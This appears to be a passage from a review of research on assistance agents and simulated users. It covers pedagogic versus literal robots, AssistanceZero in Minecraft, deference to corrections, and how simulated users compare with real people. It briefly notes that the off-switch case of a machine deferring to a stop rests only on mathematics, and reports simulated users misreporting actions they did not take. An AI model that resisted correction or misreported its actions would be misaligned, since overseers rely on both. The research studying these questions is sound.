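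The simulated users may have predicted the better method because of how they made mistakes. They erred more often when the two movements were closer in value, choosing the better one 52 percent of the time when the movements differed by 0.1 on the robot's reward scale and 95 percent of the time when they differed by 3. A method that asks hard questions therefore gets more wrong answers from these users, an effect that TiCoder's error-free simulated user could not produce.

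Bıyık and colleagues also tested a rule in simulation for when the robot should stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. The rule is optimal for a known cost, but the researchers chose the costs themselves. In their main test, the cost was lower for questions in which the two movements differed mostly in one respect, and it didn't measure how much time or patience a person had left.

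### When people are not the teachers a robot expects

A robot can also go wrong by reading too much into what someone does. Suppose it wants to know whether it may walk on the grass and watches a person take the pavement, which is always allowed. If people who don't mind grass choose either route equally often when both are allowed, the chance that grass is forbidden rises from one half to two thirds. But if the person is deliberately teaching the robot, they would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so taking the pavement means it is forbidden.

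Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a robot that expects such teaching "pedagogic" and one that expects people simply to pursue their own goal "literal". They use the same words for the people. In theory, the four combinations rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

1. pedagogic robot, pedagogic person
2. literal robot, pedagogic person
3. literal robot, literal person
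4. pedagogic robot, literal person

The proof takes three steps. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best match for a pedagogic person, so the first combination ranks ahead of the second. A person who teaches does at least as well with a literal robot as one who doesn't, so the second ranks ahead of the third. The literal robot is the best match for a literal person, so the third ranks ahead of the fourth. A robot that assumes people teach therefore earns the highest reward if the assumption is true and the lowest if it is false.

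To test this with human data, Milli and Dragan used an existing experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour could be safe or make the person lose 2 points, giving eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that the learner's points would count towards their own bonus. The robots then had to work out the rules from the recorded routes and from routes the researchers simulated.

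With simulated teachers, the pedagogic robot was more accurate than the literal one, as the theory predicts. With people who were trying to teach, it was slightly but not significantly less accurate. The pedagogic robot also did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were.

The results with people may reverse the simulated ones, but the human difference could be due to chance. The pedagogic robot had a clear advantage in simulation and no detectable advantage with these participants. They were teaching another person, so they might have behaved differently if they had known that a robot would learn from them.

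One explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of them. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about 10 points to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have departed from the model in some other way.

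Giving the robot a more accurate model of people didn't solve the problem. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. Suppose people with goal A always do y, while people with goal B do either x or y. A model that badly underestimates how often people with goal B do x predicts their behaviour poorly. But a robot using it still infers goal B correctly when it sees x, because the model links x only to that goal. The accuracy of the robot's guesses depends on how the model treats y.

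When a user leaves something out, a clarification-seeking agent must also choose between inferring the user's preference and asking about it. An agent that expects careful teaching will conclude that a customer who didn't mention a colour doesn't care about it. If the customer forgot to mention it, the agent should have asked.

### Building houses with AssistanceZero

*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) reports that assistants trained with simulated people also helped real people. Two programs learned together to collect either lemons or plums on a small grid, but only one was told which fruit to collect. People who took that program's place scored significantly higher with the trained assistant than alone. The programs could communicate only through their movements. Some assistants learned movements that served as questions, but apparently in a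 different game from the one people played.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved from two possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. Their task takes place in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player sees a transparent blueprint of a house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the player does. Both can move, place blocks, break them or do nothing. They both gain 1 point for each action that brings the building closer to the blueprint and lose 1 for each action that takes it further away.

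AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next. It then searches possible action sequences and chooses those with the best expected score. A standard learning method without this separate prediction step built almost nothing, probably because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points.

The assistant can't ask questions and mostly infers the goal and acts, so the study tests the theory behind clarification-seeking agents more than clarification itself. Acting first is reasonable here because removing a wrong block takes only one action, just as one short message can cancel the return in the bottle example.

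### Which simulated player to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues built eight models of a human player. Two learned only to finish houses efficiently. Three imitated recordings of five people, who played 18 sessions in total, half alone and half with an experienced human helper. The other three combined imitation with planning. The table shows results for four of the models playing alone. Prediction error measures how badly a model predicts people's actions, so lower is better.

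| Simulated player | Prediction error | Share of the house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency only | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficiency with planning | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning, all recordings | 1.98 | 75% |
| People | – | 80% |

The efficient players were far too good to represent real people. The imitators predicted individual actions best, but their small mistakes accumulated, so they built much more slowly than people. Adding planning to the imitators made their predictions slightly worse but brought their pace close to that of people.

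The researchers trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all of them. Assistants trained with the efficient players did worst, and those trained with the planning imitators generally did best. The researchers chose an assistant trained with a planning imitator for the human study, so that study can't show whether a worse simulated player would have produced a worse assistant for people. Suh and colleagues addressed that question by comparing chat assistants.

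### AssistanceZero with simulated and real players

The human study had 16 participants. Each built the same house five times, first alone for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human helper. Participants did not know which helper they had. The simulated player in this table is the one AssistanceZero trained with.

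| Measure | Simulated player | People |
|---|---|---|
| House completed, with AssistanceZero | 92.6% | Played until the house was complete |
| House completed, alone | 90.0% | Played until the house was complete |
| Player's building actions, with AssistanceZero | 179 | Significantly fewer than alone |
| Player's building actions, with the imitation-trained assistant | 241 | – |
| Player's building actions, alone | 245 | – |
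| Helpfulness of AssistanceZero (1–5) | Not measured | 3.1 |
| Helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant | Not measured | 1.7 |
| Helpfulness of the expert human | Not measured | 4.0 |

In simulation, AssistanceZero reduced the player's building actions by 27 percent and placed about a quarter of the house. Building actions also fell with human players, but the evidence is fairly weak because the study had only 16 participants and used a one-sided test, with p below 0.05. The simulated result may also overstate how much the assistant helps, because the assistant was tested with the same partner it had trained with.

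The ratings are clearer, because the 90 percent intervals for AssistanceZero (2.7 to 3.5) and the imitation-trained assistant (1.4 to 2.0) don't overlap. The assistant that did better in simulation also did better with people. However, the imitation-trained assistant was a weak baseline. It first learned to predict the player's actions using 10,000 simulated sessions, but it had only nine recorded sessions from which to learn how an expert helps.

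Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the actions. Such an assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, because it would score well only by finding out what the user wanted. They propose simulating the user by prompting a language model, possibly with fine-tuning on real chats, as Suh and colleagues later did.

### Deferring to a stop or a correction

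In one session, AssistanceZero deferred to a player's correction after building the walls of a house too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the rest. Participants praised its ability to learn from corrections, but the study doesn't report how often this happened or how many actions it saved, with either simulated or real players.

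*Learning Robot Objectives* gives a similar example with a robot arm. If the arm treats a person's push as a disturbance, it returns to its original path and the person has to keep pushing. The person only needs to push a little if the arm treats the push as evidence of what they want, such as for the arm to move closer to the table.

In both cases, the machine has already started to act when the person steps in. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine holds back and lets a person decide because it is unsure. A limited search found no experiment that tested this with people, and so none that compared real people with simulated ones. The claim that uncertainty makes such deference worthwhile still rests on mathematics and on simulated people whose mistakes follow a formula.

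Real people's reliability may also depend on what the machine does, since answering questions seemed to make participants in *Is That Clear?* less critical. If the same happened to the owner in the desk example, each question would lower the owner's chance of catching the next mistake. A simulation with a fixed r would leave out this effect and make waiting look more valuable than it is.

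## Improving the simulator and checking it against people

The easiest way to make a simulated user more realistic is to rewrite its prompt. Developers can also change the model behind it, or accept that its scores are wrong and check whether it still ranks agents in the right order.

### Telling the simulator to act more human

Zhou and colleagues measured how simulated customers differ from people, then wrote a persona prompt to add the missing behaviour. They instructed the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask clarifying questions, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried the prompt with GPT-5-mini on 50 τ-bench tasks.

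| Measure | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a politeness marker | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns in which the user asks for clarification | 0.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Turns that hedge | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with words of frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
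| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Similarity index (0–100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

With this prompt, the simulator became less polite and disclosed less at the start, as intended. But it hedged twice as often as people and used fewer words of frustration, although the prompt had asked for more. The agent's success rates with the simulator moved further from its success rates with people, and the overall similarity index fell by 6.3 points. This was a small test of one prompt and one model, and the researchers don't claim that prompting can never work.

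### What the similarity index leaves out

The index is a plain average of six scores, each from 0 to 100:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + ratings + calibration) / 6

The first four scores average the agreement between simulated and human rates of behaviour, such as hedging. The ratings score is 100 minus the average error in the survey answers, as a percentage of the scale, and the calibration score is 100 minus the calibration error in percentage points. Batches of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

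With the persona prompt, the reaction score fell from 73.6 to 50.1, which lowered the six-part average by 3.9 points. The worse calibration error lowered it by another 1.8, so these two scores account for most of the fall. Some of the change in the reaction score may come from very few messages. Frustration fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent of turns, which lowered agreement on that measure from 100 to 70. If the conversations averaged six user turns, that is a difference of about two messages in 300. Dashes rose from 59 to 73 percent of turns, but agreement fell only from about 6 to 5 because the simulator's rate was already so far from that of people.

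An average also lets a strength in one area hide a weakness in another. Three simulators in the full results have almost the same index:

| | GPT-3.5-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 39.9 | 48.9 | 30.8 |
| Information | 74.1 | 68.0 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 58.5 | 47.0 | 56.8 |
| Reaction | 59.9 | 43.3 | 80.0 |
| Ratings | 73.9 | 76.1 | 67.4 |
| Calibration | 66.1 | 88.6 | 86.0 |
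| Index | 62.1 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

A developer who wants realistic success rates should clearly avoid GPT-3.5-turbo, but the index gives no reason to.

For a clarification-seeking agent, the bigger problem is that none of the six scores measures whether the user answers the agent's questions, or answers them correctly. A simulator could match people's rates of hedging and pushback and still supply every missing detail when asked. Developers of such agents need to compare how many questions simulated and human users answer, how many of their answers are right, and how much they volunteer before being asked.

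### Limiting politeness or naming a country

Seshadri and colleagues made narrower changes. In one test, they told the simulated user to use words such as "please" and "sorry" at most once or twice in a conversation. In another, they gave it a typical name and a home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai. They then compared the new simulated results with their existing human results. A negative change in this table means the simulator became more accurate for that group.

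| Participants | Original calibration error | Change with less politeness | Change with their country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 11.7 | +2.4 | – |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 20.3 | −4.9 | – |
| India | 18.9 | −6.2 | −7.9 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | −4.2 | +8.6 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

Making the simulated user less polite improved the simulator's accuracy for most of the groups for which it had been least accurate. A lower success rate, rather than politeness itself, may explain the improvement. The agent succeeded slightly less often with the less polite user, which brought the simulated success rate closer to that of any group with a low rate and further from that of Standard American English speakers, which the original simulation had nearly matched. Any change that made the agent fail more often could have had a similar effect.

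Naming India raised the agent's simulated success rate to 55.6 percent, which widened the level gap for Indian participants from 3.8 points to 9.4 even though their calibration error fell. The researchers found no obvious difference in language between the simulated countries. Some of the changes in calibration error may be due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks into new difficulty groups each time, again using only five runs per task.

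### Better assistants, worse users

Switching to a more capable model doesn't reliably help either. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, similarity rose with general capability only in the GPT family, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Even there, the much older GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score of the 18 proprietary models, at 59.2.

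One possible reason is that companies train these models to be good assistants rather than users. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) therefore built UserLM-8B from a Llama 3 model without assistant training, and taught it to write the user's side of about 344,000 WildChat conversations. During training, they gave it a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details, and also taught it when to end a conversation.

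In one of their tests, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. Someone who asks a question usually can't answer it, but GPT-4o, playing the user, offered an answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the smaller GPT-4o-mini and 6 percent for UserLM-8B. A simulator that does this can reward an agent for asking clarifying questions that real users usually can't answer.

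Naous and colleagues then tested GPT-4o as an assistant to simulated users on 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6 percent when GPT-4o played the user, 73.2 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 57.4 percent with UserLM-8B. They consider the lowest figure the most realistic. The choice of simulator changed the score by up to 17 points, but nobody ran the same tasks with people, so we don't know which score is closest to what real users would get.

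UserLM-8B may have made the tasks harder in ways that people wouldn't. It conveyed about 76 percent of the information in the task, compared with roughly 85 percent for the other two. It also added demands that weren't in the task 43.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for GPT-4o. Some of these demands specified a function's name or which built-in commands to avoid. People add demands too, but a check written for the original task can't measure whether the assistant met them.

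The researchers also had to restrict the model for this test because its unfiltered messages weren't good enough. They discarded messages of more than 25 words or fewer than three, and prevented the model from ending the conversation, although that was one of the things it did most like a person. In τ-bench, nearly a third of people's messages had three words or fewer, so the lower limit may remove realistic replies.

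On τ-bench, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with real users, and the simulator's calibration error was 14.0 points, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o. UserLM-8B's training may not have prepared it for this role, because the summaries in its training were brief and a τ-bench customer has a long list of exact requirements. A fine-tuned simulator needs checking on the kind of task the developer will use it for.

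### Whether simulated users rank assistants correctly

Even an unrealistic simulator would be useful if it ranked agents correctly. To test this, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 crowd workers and nine assistants. In 450 of them, the worker picked a difficult maths problem and an assistant acted as tutor. In the other 459, the worker chose a topic and wrote an email, a blog post or a creative piece with an assistant's help. Workers rated each interaction from 1 to 10.

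For each human conversation, GPT-4o then played a user with the same problem or topic, and a language model rated the assistant. Some versions of the simulator also received a profile of the worker describing, for example, what they understood, how long their messages were and how they reacted to suggestions. The researchers compared the ratings using rank correlation across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. Rank correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

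Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in document writing. This was a better result than the persona prompt's on τ-bench, perhaps because the profiles came from real individuals rather than a general idea of how people behave. But in document writing, a simulator without a profile did just as well (0.71) when it was given the range of message lengths to use. Dou and colleagues also found that the simulators whose messages most resembled people's didn't always agree best with people's ratings.

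The tutoring figure may be optimistic for a new assistant because GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same conversation whose rating the simulation was meant to match. If a poor tutor confused a student, the profile could describe a confused student, and the simulator's input would then contain information about the tutor's quality before the simulated conversation began.

### Why a high correlation can hide a reversal

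The correlation between simulated and real scores can be perfect even when the scores themselves are far apart, because adding the same amount to every simulated score doesn't change it. It can also be high when the simulated scores put the best agents in the wrong order, as in the document-writing ratings. The comparison in this table is only approximate, because the people and the simulated users worked on different sets of topics and the two GPT-4o rows are for different versions of the model.

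| Assistant | People's rating | Simulated rating | Level gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.67 | 8.82 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.63 | 8.98 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.53 | 9.04 | 0.51 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 8.49 | 8.98 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.47 | 9.06 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 8.45 | 9.02 | 0.57 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.92 | 5.57 | −0.35 |

The Pearson correlation between people's ratings and simulated users' ratings is 0.99 across all seven assistants, but −0.79 without Phi-3 medium. Nearly all of the agreement comes from that one assistant, which both groups rated poorly. Among the other six, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rating from people and the lowest from simulated users.

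People's ratings of those six assistants differ by at most 0.22 points, with 51 conversations each. If individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between two assistants' averages would be almost 0.6. The human ratings are too close to rank these assistants, so they can't show whether the simulation reversed the order.

The published correlations across all nine assistants follow the same pattern. With full profiles, the Pearson correlation for document writing was 0.93, but the rank correlation was only 0.37. In tutoring, where people's ratings were more spread out, the rank correlation with the best profile was 0.88.

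The difference between two tutors' results can change considerably when simulated students replace people. Among human students, 65.3 percent of those tutored by GPT-4 Turbo and 70.0 percent of those tutored by Mistral Large 2 reached the right final answer. Among simulated students, the figures were 84 and 64 percent. GPT-4 Turbo was about 5 points behind with people and 20 points ahead in simulation, although the human difference is again well within its margin of error of about 18 points.

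### A simulator that follows its instructions

Developers need no human data to check whether a simulated user follows its instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) did this for seven simulators on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, a language model wrote a handful of rules based on the simulator's private instructions and later judged whether the simulator had followed them. A conversation counts as faithful only if the simulator broke none of the rules.

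The agent was always GPT-5.5, yet its average success rate ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent depending on the simulator. In nearly a quarter of the successful conversations, the simulated user had broken a rule. The most common violation was giving information before the agent asked for it, as when one simulated customer opened with a name and phone number.

The success rate hardly changed when the simulator volunteered information. It was 4 points lower on average, but the direction of the effect varied. In successful conversations, however, the volunteered information led the agent to ask 0.26 fewer questions and make 1.06 fewer tool calls. A developer who looks only at the success rate could therefore miss that the simulator has removed some of the need for clarification.

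Like the similarity index, the fidelity score has the weakness of combining different faults. Simulators that were good at withholding information weren't noticeably better at following their other instructions. The judge also found nothing wrong in 23 of the 54 telephone-support conversations in which the simulated user failed to take an action the task required, such as changing a setting on the phone.

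Jain and Sandhu point out that a simulator can follow its instructions without resembling real people. Real customers often start by giving their name and order number, which would break the rule against volunteering information. A simulator that always waits to be asked could make an agent ask more questions than people would need. Fidelity to instructions is still worth checking first, because a simulator that claims to have changed a setting when it hasn't is wrong however customers behave.

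### Screening in simulation and confirming with people

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, drawn from every domain and including easy and hard ones. The report should say whether the ranking and the main conclusions held. For clarification-seeking agents, the procedure could look like this:

1. Before running anything, choose the comparison that matters, such as asking against not asking, and the smallest difference that would change the decision.
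2. Run every agent with several simulators, including one that volunteers little. Read some of the conversations to make sure the simulators follow their instructions.
3. Keep the leading agents and a version that never asks, and run them again in new simulated conversations. The winner among many agents usually owes part of its lead to luck.
4. Choose the tasks for the human test, using separate runs to judge their difficulty. Assign people to agents at random, with the same agent versions and the same success check as in the simulation.
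5. Report success, question rate, the share of questions answered and satisfaction for both kinds of user. Give the difference between agents in each condition, with its interval, and the effect gap.

Agreement between several simulators is reassuring, but it can't replace testing with people because the simulators may share the same faults. Developers who use human conversations to improve a simulator should check it against different human conversations.

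Testing with people is expensive when two agents perform similarly. Suppose one agent leads another by 5 points in simulation and both succeed about 60 percent of the time. By the earlier sample-size formula, reducing the margin of error with people to 5 points takes about 740 conversations per agent. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point difference takes about 1,500 per agent, or 3,000 in total, which would cost $19,500 at the $6.50 that Dou and colleagues paid for each document-writing conversation. With only 150 conversations per agent, the agent that is really 5 points better would score lower almost one time in five.

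Choosing tasks carefully can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed. Suppose the two agents differ only when a request is incomplete, and a quarter of requests are. A 5-point difference overall is then a 20-point difference on the incomplete requests, and about 95 conversations per agent on those tasks give the same 80 percent chance of detecting it. The developers should pick these tasks because the request is missing information, not because one agent did better on them in simulation. They should also include some complete requests, since an agent that asks too many questions may do no worse on those tasks but take up more of people's time.
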